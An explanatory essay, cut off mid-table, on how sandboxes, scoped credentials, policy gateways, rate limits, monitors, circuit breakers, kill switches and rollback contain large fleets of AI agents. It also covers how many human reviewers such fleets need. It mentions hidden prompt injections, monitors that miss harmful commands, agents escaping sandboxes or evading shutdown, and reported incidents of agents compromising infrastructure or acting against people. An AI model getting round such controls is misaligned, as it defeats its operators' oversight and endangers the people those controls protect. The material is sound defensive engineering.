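# Containment, monitoring and fail-safe mechanisms for high-throughput AI systems, and why they lag behind scaling

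## What containment means for AI systems that act at high speed

Containment limits what an AI system can do, monitoring tracks what it does, and fail-safe mechanisms bring it to a safe stop. If a company runs 1,000 AI agents that each take 60 actions an hour, these mechanisms must cover 60,000 actions an hour, including at night and at weekends.

An agent is an AI model that carries out a task over many steps by using tools such as a browser, a command line or a database. An action is one use of a tool, such as editing a file, sending a payment or running a command that deletes database records. According to *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026), a legal study of the European Union's AI Act, agents differ from earlier AI tools in two ways. They plan across long sequences of actions, whereas the older tools answered one request at a time, and they do so with only limited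 or intermittent human oversight.

If a chatbot suggests a bad database command, the user has to copy and run it, and might notice the problem first. An agent runs the command itself, and a minute later it takes its next action, which may build on the mistake. Meanwhile, 999 other agents are doing the same sort of thing.

Large numbers of agents are hard to manage because they often share a model, a set of instructions, a password or a faulty tool, so many can fail at once. If a firm has 1,000 human clerks, each with a 1% chance of a serious mistake on any given day, it can plan for roughly ten mistakes every day. If it instead runs 1,000 copies of one model that share a flaw which shows up on 1% of days, the average is still ten a day, but all 1,000 copies make a mistake on about one day in a hundred and none do on the other days. Real agents fall somewhere in between, since they work on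 different tasks with different data, but a safeguard designed for a steady rate of mistakes could still fail badly when many agents go wrong on the same day.

A high-throughput AI system is an AI system, or a group of them, that takes actions faster or in greater numbers than people can check individually. A group can meet this definition even if each agent in it is slow. A person could follow one agent that takes one action a minute, but 1,000 such agents would take 1,000 actions a minute.

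### Before, during and after an action

Containment means limiting in advance what an AI system can reach, change or spend, and stopping harm from spreading once something goes wrong. Monitoring means using software, often another AI model, to examine the system's activity and flag what looks wrong. A fail-safe puts the system into a safer state when part of it fails or it exceeds a limit.

Suppose 200 of the company's agents pay suppliers' invoices. Before they pay anything, the company can limit which accounts they may access, following the principle of least privilege, which gives a system only the permissions its task needs. It can confine them to a sandbox, an isolated computing environment with restricted access to files, networks and credentials. It can also cap how many payments they make in an hour and how much they spend.

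While a payment is under way, a monitor can compare it with the invoice. A human checkpoint can hold any payment above a certain sum until a person approves it. A circuit breaker can automatically pause all 200 agents when errors pass a threshold.

Once a bad payment has gone out, the company needs a kill switch, which halts the agents or cuts off their access on command, and rollback, which returns data or software to an earlier state known to be good. Rollback will repair the company's own ledger, but it won't bring back money that has reached someone else's bank. The time from the first harmful action to an effective halt is called the stopping delay. At 60,000 actions an hour, each minute of delay allows another 1,000 actions.

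The timing is less clear-cut in practice. For example, the company sets a rate limit in advance, but the limit only takes effect while the agents are working. "A safer state" usually means a halt, but agents that stop halfway through moving a customer database may leave two incomplete copies behind, so someone has to decide beforehand what "safe" means for each job.

### Accidents, misuse and unintended goals

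A safeguard that works well against one kind of problem can be nearly useless against another. If an invoice agent accidentally misplaces a decimal point and tries to pay a supplier a hundred times too much, a cap on payment size catches the error because nobody is trying to get around the cap.

Misuse starts with a person, such as a dishonest employee who tells the agents to pay a supplier that doesn't exist, or an outsider who hides an instruction in a document the agents read. Each payment may be small and look ordinary, so the size cap does little to stop them. The company has to check who is giving the instructions and who is receiving the money.

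A system can also pursue a goal that nobody intended. An agent told to reduce the number of unpaid invoices could delete them, without any attack and using only commands it has permission to run. Checking who gave the order would not help, because the order was legitimate. A capable enough system might also try to get around limits that block its goal, so the limits and the monitor have to sit where the agent cannot alter them.

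The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review written with guidance from more than 100 experts, sorts the risks somewhat differently. It keeps malicious use separate but groups unreliability and loss of control under "malfunctions". It also has a category for systemic risks, such as effects on the labour market, which sandboxes and kill switches could do little about. Splitting the malfunctions helps in choosing safeguards, because an agent that is merely unreliable does not work around its limits.

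A single case can involve both error and misuse. In 2025 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, had Claude run a small office vending machine. As Gardhouse and colleagues recount, Claude repeatedly sold novelty metal cubes below cost, which looks like error. It also gave steep discounts to employees who asked for them, which is closer to misuse. A later version, running at the headquarters of the *Wall Street Journal*, lost more than $1,000 and gave away a PlayStation 5. The sums were trivial, but a simple price floor would have limited the losses from both the cubes and the discounts, without anyone having to work out which were error and which were misuse. Hard limits have this advantage over safeguards that depend on a correct diagnosis.

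### How much agents now do

The most detailed figures on whether a company could realistically have 1,000 agents come from OpenAI, which has measured how its own researchers use coding agents. Before June 2026, the agents' total running time in its research organisation was less than the total time people worked. OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, published on 6 September 2026, reports that by mid-August agents were running for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour.

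OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), a sequel published on 18 November, reports that in October the median researcher used $2,400 worth of agent work a day at the prices OpenAI charges outside developers. Running time averaged 5.7 agent workdays per researcher per day, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), a news report on the sequel, and more than two thirds of the researchers averaged daily peaks of at least four agents at once. A firm of 250 people who all worked that way would reach 1,000 agents whenever their peaks coincided. At the example's pace of one action a minute, 5.7 workdays, or about 46 hours of running time, would mean some 2,700 actions a day for each researcher.

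Use of AI agents at OpenAI is growing very fast. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* measures use by the amount of text the company's models generated for staff. For the median user in research, that amount was 56 times higher in June 2026 than in November 2025, doubling about every five weeks. It rose 32-fold in customer support and 13-fold in the legal department, so the growth isn't confined to programmers. Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, written for Epoch AI, an institute that tracks trends in the field, reports a similar rate. The medians in the two *Research acceleration* reports are also consistent with this growth, rising from more than $600 a day in mid-August to $2,400 by October.

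Few other companies will have similar numbers yet, because OpenAI makes the agents and does not pay list prices for them. OpenAI based the August ratio on the hours that agents ran, although Fortune (2026) described it as three days of research output for every day that a human researcher worked. An agent can run for hours and produce nothing useful. The number of actions matters most for containment, but these figures cover only running time and spending, which are proxies for it.

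METR, an organisation that tests what AI models can do, measures a model's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task at which METR predicts the model will succeed half the time (*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*). Task length is the time a human expert needs, and the agent itself may take much less. On 20 November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported for METR in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, most of them in software. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025 and now doubles about every 3.6 months, or grows roughly tenfold in a year.

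The growth rate is more certain than the level. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis on the forum LessWrong, reworked METR's calculation to allow for uncertainty in how long the human experts really need. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons themselves could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the human times had a systematic error as large as the usual difference between one person and another. The doubling time could also change if METR's stronger human testers took on the harder tasks, a possible bias that remains untested.

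The writer Ramez Naam goes much further in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), arguing that test tasks are far tidier than real work. He extrapolates a METR-style horizon of 26.7 hours for September 2026, at 80% success, and compares it with data from inside OpenAI and Google that imply horizons 133 and 177 times shorter, or about 12 and 9 minutes. The 26.7 hours is Naam's reconstruction from a different index, not a METR measurement, so some of the gap may come from his method. His argument is still a serious objection to reading the METR chart as a forecast of what agents can do unsupervised in an office.

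The unreliability of AI agents on long tasks may strengthen the case for containing them, because people already give them jobs that would take a person hours. OpenAI estimated that in October its agents completed, unaided, 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%, The Rundown AI reported, adding that researchers had changed which tasks they delegated, so better choices could account for some of the improvement. Success also varied widely by type of work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) gives a success rate of 79% for checking on training runs and a failure rate of 75% for complex code in the systems that run finished models. Agents that people leave alone for hours, and that fail about half the time, need limits more than agents that always succeed.

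### The claim in three parts

People who worry that safeguards lag behind scaling may have any of three claims in mind:

1. Safeguards are missing.
2. Safeguards exist but are inadequate.
3. Too little is invested in safeguards relative to the scale of the systems.

A company's spending on containment can be a poor guide to its safety. One company could spend heavily on a monitor that misses most of what it should catch. Another could spend almost nothing and still be safe because its agents do harmless work under a strict spending cap.

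On 20 July 2026, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI temporarily shut down the service that ran the agents' computing environments for training. It paused one kind of training on its newest models for two weeks, tightened restrictions and extended its monitoring. The company therefore had a way to stop, which counts against the first claim, but used it only after the compromise, which supports the second. Nobody can tell from these facts whether spending more money beforehand would have prevented the compromise.

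Evidence that safeguards are missing would include inventories of running systems that have no kill switch or no monitor, or incidents in which operators had no way to halt an agent. Records of companies using such mechanisms would be evidence against that claim. Published documents are weaker evidence either way, because a firm may have a kill switch it never mentions or describe one it has never tried. Bengio and colleagues counted 12 companies that published or updated documents in 2025 on how they plan to manage the risks of more capable models, but such plans don't show that a company has a working kill switch.

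Whether safeguards are adequate depends on how well they perform. Tests in which monitors miss harmful actions would support the claim that safeguards are inadequate, as would incidents in which a working safeguard acted too late. Tests at realistic speed and volume with few misses would count against it, as would cases in which a limit kept a failure small. Contained failures seldom make the news, so a collection of reported incidents will make safeguards look worse than they are. Tests can make them look better than they are if they leave out shared failures that hit many agents at once.

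The investment claim is the hardest to settle because it needs a standard for how much spending would be enough. Fortune reported in September that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had called for a voluntary slowdown by AI companies and for mandatory safety rules, but that is a judgement about danger, not direct evidence about budgets. A falling ratio of safety spending to agent use wouldn't settle the matter either. Hardly any budget can keep up with use that doubles every month, and not every safeguard needs more money as use grows. Setting a spending cap takes about the same work for 2,000 agents as for 1,000, whereas human review of every action takes twice as many people. Good evidence for the claim would be spending that falls behind on the safeguards whose cost does rise with use, together with harm that more spending would have prevented. The claim would be doubtful if the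 cost of checking an action fell as fast as the number of actions rose, or if extra money bought little extra protection.

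## How sandboxes, rate limits, monitors and kill switches work

Suppose one of the company's 1,000 agents manages the customer database, and an employee asks it to free some disk space. The agent treats old orders as dispensable and prepares a command to delete 40,000 of them from the production database, the live copy the business runs on. Some of those orders are still under warranty. The agent may have misjudged which records matter, or it may have read a support ticket in which an outsider had hidden an instruction to delete them.

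*Containing the Autonomous Operator* (Podala Narasimha, 2026) describes layers of safeguards that could stop such a command. The design is for Kubernetes, a widely used system for running and managing programs across many machines, and it assumes that an attacker already controls every choice the agent makes. An instruction such as "never delete customer data" then guarantees nothing, so every safeguard that matters has to sit outside the model. NVIDIA's *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents* reaches the same conclusion from six months of tests on several agents. The company's red team, which attacks systems to find their weaknesses, routinely got past safeguards that relied on a model's judgement. Podala Narasimha gives no measurements, so the paper is better evidence of what a company could build than of how well the design would work.

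### Credentials, sandboxes and network limits

Before a database carries out a command, it checks the sender's credential, a password or digital token that shows who is asking and what they may do. A scoped credential allows only certain operations on certain data. If an agent's credential lets it read orders but not delete them, the database refuses a delete command, whatever reasons the agent gives. In Podala Narasimha's design, every agent has its own identity, can only read unless someone grants it more, and uses tokens that soon expire. An agent working on an employee's behalf gets only the permissions that both of them hold, so a junior analyst can't use it to delete orders they couldn't delete themselves.

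Weak access control was the most common failure that NVIDIA's testers found. Several agents held individual employees' credentials and were open to any authorised user of the internal network. A safer design is to have a separate program, called a tool server, hold the credentials and carry out approved operations for the agent, so that the agent never sees a password it could leak.

Scoped credentials help less when the agent's job includes the dangerous operation. If the agent has to delete expired orders every month, its credential may well let it delete unexpired orders too. Kubernetes permissions are similarly coarse. If they let an agent change how many copies of a program are running, they can't stop it from choosing zero. Kubernetes therefore also has admission control, which checks the content of a request before Kubernetes carries it out. Podala Narasimha's sample rule refuses an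 agent's request to delete a running program or cut it to zero copies. The rule doesn't protect database rows, so the company would need a similar rule in the database itself.

The sample also shows how easily a rule can fail to catch the actions it is meant to block. It applies to requests that carry an agent's own identity, but in the full design agents act through tool servers, which have their own identities. If an operator copied the rule unchanged, it would stop an agent that contacted Kubernetes directly but miss a deletion that came through a tool server. The full architecture covers both identities.

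Agents also write and run their own code, and a sandbox limits what that code can touch. Containers are the usual way to separate programs on one machine, but they share the core of the operating system, the kernel, and a single flaw in it can let code escape. Podala Narasimha recommends stronger isolation, using either gVisor, which puts an extra layer between the code and the kernel, or Kata Containers, which gives each sandbox its own small virtual machine. The sample sandbox has one processor core, one gigabyte of memory and no credentials, and the design discards each sandbox at the end of the session. In late 2026, Google's Kubernetes service offered a managed sandbox for agents and Microsoft's offered isolation by virtual machine, while Amazon's customers had to install and patch their own.

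A sandbox doesn't stop a command that the agent sends through an approved tool, so the deletion would leave the sandbox as an ordinary request to the database tool. A sealed sandbox would prevent it, but then the agent could not maintain the database. In *Distributional AGI Safety*, a Google DeepMind paper on large groups of interacting agents, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) call this the leakage problem: every channel that agents use for useful work is also a channel for harm. They favour a permeable sandbox in which designers define every channel, watch it and control what passes through it.

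A network allow-list names the destinations that the agent may contact and blocks all others. Podala Narasimha's list has three entries: the service that looks up network addresses, the gateway that handles tool calls, and the model itself. The agent cannot reach the database directly, so even with a stolen password it would have to send the deletion through the gateway. The list also keeps the agent from copying the orders to an outside server. NVIDIA's testers found that their attacks were slower and less reliable against agents with strict limits of this kind.

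The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, tightened its agents' internet access in 2026. The institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that agents in one of its security tests had acted against real people, which was not part of their task. An allow-list, which permits connections only to approved addresses, would not catch every such problem because it doesn't check what a connection is for. A deletion command can go to an approved address, and so can any confidential text the agent reads if another company hosts the model.

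### Rules for single actions and for sequences

Every tool call has to pass through the policy gateway, a program that checks which agent is calling which tool, for which user and with what arguments (the details of the call). It then allows the call, refuses it or holds it for approval. The arguments matter because deleting one test record and deleting 40,000 orders may use the same tool.

Podala Narasimha sets different permission levels for different environments. Programmers try things out in development and rehearse them in staging, and mistakes in either place do much less damage than mistakes in production.

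| Type of action | Development | Staging | Production |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read | Automatic | Automatic | Automatic |
| Propose a change | Automatic | Automatic | Automatic, but a person reviews the proposal before it takes effect |
| Make a change | Automatic | Goes ahead, with a notice to staff | Needs approval |
| Delete | Needs approval | Needs approval | Refused |

Under this scheme the agent can never delete the 40,000 orders itself. It can only propose the deletion for a person to review, and the system keeps a history of such changes so that someone can reverse them. The gateway's rules deliberately overlap with those at the point where the command takes effect. The gateway has more information about the user and the session, but an agent may bypass it. Maintaining two sets of rules is extra work, and Podala Narasimha lists the risk that they become inconsistent among the remaining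 problems.

A gateway also doesn't check whether a permitted action is wise. Suppose the company does allow deletions in production, up to 100 records per call. The agent can then delete all 40,000 orders in 400 calls without breaking the limit. It may do this without trying to evade anything, since splitting a large job into batches is good practice.

Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026), in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, argue that rules should judge an agent's whole path, meaning the sequence of steps it has taken so far. Each rule uses the agent's identity, its path, its proposed next action and the relevant state of the organisation to estimate the probability that the action would violate a policy. Their simplest example is an agent that reads a database and then emails somebody outside the company. Either step alone is harmless, but together they may leak data. Ordinary access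 control can't catch this because it ignores what the agent did before, and a filter that looks for sensitive words in the email may find none.

For the database agent, a path rule could add up the records deleted that day and refuse any call that would take the total past 100. It could also refuse any deletion unless the path already contains a finished backup. All agents need to share one count, since ten agents with separate counts could each delete 100 records. Two calls that arrive at the same moment must also not both read the old total.

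Podala Narasimha uses a simpler rule of this type and credits it to the programmer Simon Willison and to Meta. Serious harm usually requires an agent to have three things in one session: exposure to untrusted text, access to sensitive data or powerful actions, and the ability to communicate outside or change something. Removing any one of them limits the damage. The company could have one agent read and summarise support tickets, and have another, which never sees the original text, propose deletions.

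Kaptein and colleagues report no experiments, and they warn that blocking one path may push an agent onto another that nobody anticipated. Path rules also work only if someone thought of the harmful sequence in advance. For example, a rule that counts deletions would miss an agent that overwrote 40,000 orders with blanks.

### Rate limits and spending caps

A rate limit slows an agent down without judging what it does. The usual method is the token bucket, in which a token is simply a permit for one request and has nothing to do with the digital tokens that serve as credentials. The bucket has a capacity *C* and refills at a steady rate of *r* permits a second. Each request uses up one permit, and if the bucket is empty the system refuses the request. After *t* seconds without requests, a bucket that held *b* permits holds

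min(*C*, *b* + *rt*).

The agent can therefore make at most *C* + *rt* requests in any period of *t* seconds. Take a bucket with a capacity of 20 and a refill of one permit a second, and suppose a runaway agent sends five requests every second, starting when the bucket is full:

| Second | Permits at the start | Requests let through | Requests refused | Permits left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 5 | 0 | 15 |
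| 2 | 16 | 5 | 0 | 11 |
| 3 | 12 | 5 | 0 | 7 |
| 4 | 8 | 5 | 0 | 3 |
| 5 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| 6 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 0 |

From then on, one request a second gets through. In the first minute, the bucket lets through 79 of the agent's 300 requests. A plain counter that allows 60 requests a minute and resets on the minute would let fewer through, but it allows larger bursts. An agent could send 60 requests just before the reset and 60 just after it, getting 120 through in about two seconds, when the bucket would allow at most 22.

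At 100 records per call, the agent needs 400 calls to delete the 40,000 orders. This would take 80 seconds without a limit, and takes six minutes and 20 seconds with the bucket. The extra five minutes help only if a person or a monitor is watching. The company would do better to require one permit per record, which would make the same deletion take about 11 hours.

Anthropic's *Rate limits* describes the token buckets that control access to the Claude models. A limit of 60 requests a minute may be enforced as one request a second, so short bursts can fail. The standard limits range from 1,000 to 13,000 requests a minute, depending on the model and the customer's tier. The company's 1,000 agents, each making one request a minute, would stay within even the lowest limit. Anthropic sets these limits to prevent abuse and share out its capacity, and one agent deleting orders would not trigger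 them. The company therefore needs much tighter limits of its own for each agent and each tool.

Unlike a rate limit, a monthly spending cap doesn't refill during the month. On Anthropic's standard tiers the cap is $500, $1,000 or $200,000, and a customer who reaches it can't use the service again until the first day of the next month unless they get a higher limit. A cap eventually stops an agent that wastes a little money every hour, which a rate limit would never do. But it also stops every harmless agent on the account, possibly in the middle of a job, and it doesn't prevent cheap, destructive actions such as deleting the orders, which might cost a few cents.

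Heavy users can outgrow the standard caps. If 250 people each spent $2,400 a day on agents, the rate of OpenAI's median researcher in October, they would together spend $600,000 a day and pass the highest standard cap in eight hours. Anthropic sets no monthly cap for customers on its custom tier and arranges limits with them individually. The customers with the most agents may therefore depend most on caps they set themselves.

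### Monitors and circuit breakers

A monitor is the first of these layers that might take the warranties into account. If the company gives a monitoring model the employee's request, the agent's steps so far and the proposed command, the model can assess whether deleting these orders is a sensible way to free disk space. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reports that it is now common for such a model to review an agent's actions, its written reasoning or both. UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) says that a monitor that finds something wrong can trigger an automatic safeguard or call for human review. The monitor can prevent the deletion if it checks the command before it runs, but checking the logs afterwards can only shorten the stopping delay.

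This kind of monitor is itself a model, so it makes the same kinds of mistakes as the agent. If both are copies of one model, the monitor may overlook the warranties for the same reason the agent did. NVIDIA's testers also found that model-based reviewers tend to approve commands common in everyday programming, even though such commands can do harm. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties monitors rely on are weakening, and that reading a model's reasoning is becoming a less dependable way to monitor it.

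Simpler monitors compare numbers with a baseline. They raise an alert when an agent suddenly uses a new type of command, works in an unfamiliar part of the system or makes far more calls than usual. Podala Narasimha considers a burst of refused calls an especially strong sign that somebody has planted instructions for the agent. Numerical monitors need little computation and are hard to manipulate with persuasive text, but they don't analyse the content of a command, so a harmful deletion wouldn't raise an alert if it were about the size of the usual monthly clean-up.

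A circuit breaker connects such a measurement to an automatic pause. It has three states, with names from electrical wiring:

- **Closed.** Actions go through as normal while the breaker counts failures.
- **Open.** The count has passed the threshold, say five failures in ten minutes, and the breaker blocks every action.
- **Half-open.** After a set wait, the breaker lets a few trial actions through. It closes again if they succeed and reopens if they fail.

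The half-open state suits a web service that may recover by itself, but it is a poor fit for an agent that deletes things, since the trial action might be another deletion. Podala Narasimha's breaker instead hands the problem to a person. It opens after repeated failed attempts to repair the same thing, after repeated refusals by the gateway, or when a change doesn't improve the measurement that prompted it. The paper's example is an agent that keeps restarting a program when the fault is in a database elsewhere, making matters worse each time. Podala Narasimha regards such loops as the most likely harm in practice because they don't require an attacker.

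Tomašev and colleagues propose circuit breakers that respond in steps for large groups of agents. A rapid rise in transactions between agents might first trigger higher transaction costs or tighter rate limits for the busiest ones. The most severe step pauses all non-essential activity, and full activity resumes only after an analysis has identified the problem. Graduated steps make a false alarm less disruptive, so the operator can set the early thresholds low.

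Every automatic trigger measures something someone chose in advance. Stephen Bigelow, writing for the trade publication TechTarget, points out that a switch meant to prevent data leaks needs a tool that examines outgoing data. In the database case, 400 successful deletions produce no errors, so a breaker that counts errors stays closed. A breaker that counts deleted records would open, but only if someone had anticipated this failure and set a threshold. Even then, if the count updates once a minute, the runaway agent with the token bucket could delete 7,900 orders before the breaker reacts. A breaker also can't stop a single command that deletes everything, because the damage is complete before the breaker has anything to count.

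A manual stop button is meant to cover failures that nobody foresaw, but someone has to notice the failure first. If orders go missing, for example, the first sign might be a customer's warranty claim three weeks later.

### Kill switches, from one agent to a data centre

Podala Narasimha's kill switch is a single command that withdraws the agent's identity, shuts down its program, cuts it off from the network and ends its sessions at the gateway. Withdrawing the identity is enough on its own, even if the program keeps running, because every tool call has to pass a check that the agent now fails. This only works if the agent has no other route to its tools, so the kill switch depends on the credential and network layers having blocked those routes.

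Some activity can continue after a stop command. A database may already be carrying out a deletion, and will finish it unless someone cancels it there. If a system accepts a token until it expires, an agent with a five-minute token can keep its access for up to five minutes. The agent may also have passed part of the job to other agents. Tomašev and colleagues say that stopping an agent reliably requires tracking every sub-task it has started or delegated, which gets harder as groups of agents grow and cross company boundaries.

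A stop command may never arrive if the network fails. TechTarget recommends that an agent drop into a locked or limited mode when it loses contact with its control system. One way to do this is to have the agent stop after one minute unless the control system renews its permission to act.

Stopping is safer for some systems but not for others. Podala Narasimha's sample admission rule refuses a request if the check itself breaks down, which is clearly right for deletions. Cloudflare (2025), which carries traffic for a large share of the world's websites, chose the opposite for much of its network after an outage on 5 December 2025. If a configuration file is corrupt, its systems are to fall back on an earlier good version or let traffic through unchecked, because refusing traffic would take customers' websites offline.

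The company can stop its own agent, but other people hold switches too. Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji (2026), in *AI Kill Switches*, written for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, sort kill switches by the level of technology at which they act. Each level has one or more owners with the technical power to use the switch, who may not be the people who developed the AI system. Applied to the database agent, the levels look roughly like this:

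| Level | Example of a stop | Who would usually hold the switch | What else it stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | Withdraw its credentials | The company running the agent | The agent's other unfinished jobs |
| User account | Suspend the company's access to the model | The firm that sells access | All 1,000 of the company's agents |
| Network | Block one internet address, or many | Network operators | Other traffic from those addresses |
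| Model service | Switch the model off | The model's developer or its cloud host | Every customer's work with that model |
| Chip | Disconnect the chip | The data-centre operator | Other jobs that use the chip |
| Data centre | Cut the power or the network | The operator or its suppliers | Everything in the building |

A stop that shuts off more may do more collateral damage, and a single level can offer both narrow and broad stops. If the company's database runs in the same data centre as the agent, cutting the power stops the deletion partway but also takes the database down. The first row is enough for an ordinary accident. Feldgoise and colleagues say that a supplier could block a malicious customer by restricting access or filtering internet addresses, but that an agent that has escaped its sandbox without the operator's knowledge may require several broader switches at once. Switching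 off the model service doesn't stop an agent that runs on a copy of the model elsewhere.

Whoever orders a stop has to find out where the problem comes from, which switch would end it with the least disruption, and who controls that switch and how to reach them, then check whether the stop worked. If a group of misbehaving agents takes 1,000 actions a minute in total, it will take another 20,000 during 20 minutes of phone calls. A company can work out most of the answers in advance for its own agents, but few of them for an incident that starts in someone else's system.

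*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) addresses much larger dangers than a mistaken deletion. It lists controls that could enforce a halt, including kill switches in chips, limits on the connections between chips and outside measurements of what a data centre is computing. Before using them, somebody would have to decide which data centres need watching and which model abilities should trigger a response, so the difficulty of choosing triggers in advance also applies across a whole industry.

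These switches are easier to design for a faulty system than for one that resists being shut down. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reports that AI companies are already building emergency brakes, but that researchers don't yet know whether people could stop a system designed to evade them.

### Rollback

If the deletion gets through every layer, the company has to restore the orders. Suppose it makes a backup at 2 a.m. and the agent deletes the orders at 2 p.m. Restoring the whole database brings them back but wipes out 12 hours of new orders. If the database also logs every change, staff can recover those too by replaying the log up to the moment before the deletion. Alternatively, they can copy only the 40,000 deleted orders from the backup, provided nothing that depends on them has changed since.

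Rollback needs an earlier state that is known to be good, and the damage may be older than the backups. If an agent has been entering wrong warranty dates undetected for 45 days and the company keeps backups for 30, every backup contains errors. Restoring the oldest one removes the last 30 days of errors but also loses that month's legitimate work. The agent also must not be able to change or delete the backups, because an agent told to free disk space could well delete old backups first.

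Restoring the database doesn't reset the notes that many agents keep between sessions. A false instruction in those notes can send the agent back to the same orders the next day. Podala Narasimha's design therefore labels each note with its source and lets staff restore the agent's memory to an earlier point. The company's backups cannot undo effects outside the company, such as an email telling 40,000 customers that their orders no longer exist.

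A clean stop makes rollback easier. TechTarget distinguishes a hard stop, which ends everything at once, from a quarantine, which suspends the faulty task and leaves the rest of the system running. If the agent deletes records in transactions, which the database completes or cancels as a whole, a stop partway through a transaction undoes only the current batch. Earlier batches must be restored from the backup.

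### Why an untested kill switch decays

A kill switch may go unused for months, and if it breaks in that time, nobody knows until they need it. Emergency valves in chemical plants have the same problem. Engineers measure this risk as the average probability of failure on demand, the chance that a device won't work when it has to. Lundteigen and Rausand, in *Chapter 8. Calculation of PFD using RBD*, define it as the probability that the device has already failed, averaged over the time between two tests.

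Let hidden failures occur at a rate of λ a year, and let someone test the switch every *T* years and repair whatever is wrong. The probability that the switch has failed by time *t* after a test is 1 − *e*^(−λ*t*), which is close to λ*t* when λ*t* is small. It climbs from zero just after a test to about λ*T* just before the next, so the average is half of that:

average probability of failure on demand ≈ λ*T*/2.

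If the switch develops a hidden failure once every ten years on average (λ = 0.1 a year), yearly tests leave a 0.1 × 1/2, or 5%, chance that it has failed when needed. Monthly tests reduce this to 0.1 × (1/12)/2, or about 0.4%. If nobody tests the switch for ten years, the formula overstates the risk because λ*T* is no longer small, but the exact calculation still gives an average of 37% over the period and 63% by the end of the tenth year.

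*Appendix 3 Partial Proof Testing Example*, from Britain's Health and Safety Executive, limits the formula to devices that are needed at most about once a year and can be repaired quickly compared with the time between tests. The formula doesn't apply to a switch that staff use every week, because using it reveals its faults. When devices work in a chain, their failure probabilities add up. If a stop depends on a monitor, a control program and a credential system, each with a 5% chance of failure, it fails about 15% of the time.

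The rate of 0.1 is an illustration, not an estimate for AI systems. A stop command can fail when the system around it changes, even though software doesn't wear out. If a programmer gives the agent a second credential, for example, the command may still withdraw only the original one. Faults like this arrive with updates rather than at a constant rate, so a company that changes its agents every week should test after each change as well as on a schedule. With an average of two hidden failures a year, even monthly tests would leave a failure probability of about 8%.

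How much of the switch a test covers also matters. In an HSE example, a valve with 0.016 dangerous failures a year and a full test every four years has an average failure probability of 3.2%. Adding a partial test every three months, which finds the faults behind 0.009 of those 0.016 failures, lowers the probability to 1.5%. Testing the same parts every hour would hardly lower it further, because the untested parts alone contribute 1.4%. A partial test of a kill switch might check that an idle agent loses its credentials, but not that the switch can stop an agent that is halfway through a deletion and has given work to three others.

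A kill switch can have a hidden fault even if it has worked before. Cloudflare has one that disables faulty rules in its web-security software, and staff had used it successfully several times. On 5 December 2025, they applied it for the first time to a rule that runs another set of rules. The switch skipped the rule as intended, but the code that ran next crashed because the rule had produced no result. That error had gone unnoticed for many years. The outage lasted about 25 minutes and affected customers who accounted for about 28% of Cloudflare's web traffic.

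The command reached Cloudflare's whole network within seconds, through a system that doesn't roll changes out gradually. Emergency stops need that sort of speed, and TechTarget advises that a kill switch for agents take effect in fractions of a second. But a fault in a fast switch spreads just as quickly. Automated alerts led Cloudflare to declare an incident three minutes after the change, and staff took another 21 minutes to reverse it.

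## What calculation shows about review and stopping at scale

Simple arithmetic gives a rough estimate of how many people the company would need to review its 1,000 agents, and how much the agents could do before anyone stopped them. Every input below is an assumption, chosen to be plausible and easy to change.

| Input | Assumed value |
|---|---|
| Agents | 1,000 |
| Actions | 60 an hour each, 60,000 in total |
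| Actions held for a person to review | 2% |
| Time per review | 2 minutes |
| Harmful actions | 1 in 100,000 |
| Harmful actions that the monitor flags | 95% |
| Harmless actions that the monitor wrongly flags | 1% |

The share of actions held for review is larger than the monitor's 1% because fixed rules, such as a payment limit, also send actions to people.

### How many reviewers the company needs

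Reviewing two per cent of 60,000 actions an hour means 1,200 reviews. At two minutes each, they take 2,400 minutes, which is full-time work for 40 people. Keeping 40 reviewers on duty day and night takes 168 employees on 40-hour weeks, not counting holiday cover. If people reviewed every action, the company would need 2,000 reviewers on duty at a time.

Forty reviewers would still not be enough, because flags arrive unevenly. Reviewers lose any time they spend idle in a quiet spell, so a team with no slack never catches up after a busy one. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, apply a standard formula from queueing theory to people who check AI output. For one reviewer, it is

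average wait = ρ/(1 − ρ) × (1 + *c*²)/2 × *s*.

Here ρ is the share of time the reviewer is busy and *s* is the average review time. The term *c*² measures how much review times vary. It is 0 if every review takes equally long, and 1 in a common textbook case where most reviews are short and a few are long. Waits rise sharply as the reviewer gets busier because the first factor is 1 when the reviewer is busy half the time, 9 at 90% and 99 at 99%.

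A team that shares one queue does much better, since a flag waits only if everybody is busy. *SARC* (2026), a design for enforcing rules on agents, uses the version of the formula for teams. With *c*² = 1 and flags arriving at random, the average waits are:

| Share of time busy | One reviewer | 40 reviewers sharing a queue |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 8 minutes | 2 seconds |
| 90% | 18 minutes | 12 seconds |
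| 95% | 38 minutes | 40 seconds |
| 99% | 3 hours 18 minutes | 4.6 minutes |
| 100% | Grows without limit | Grows without limit |

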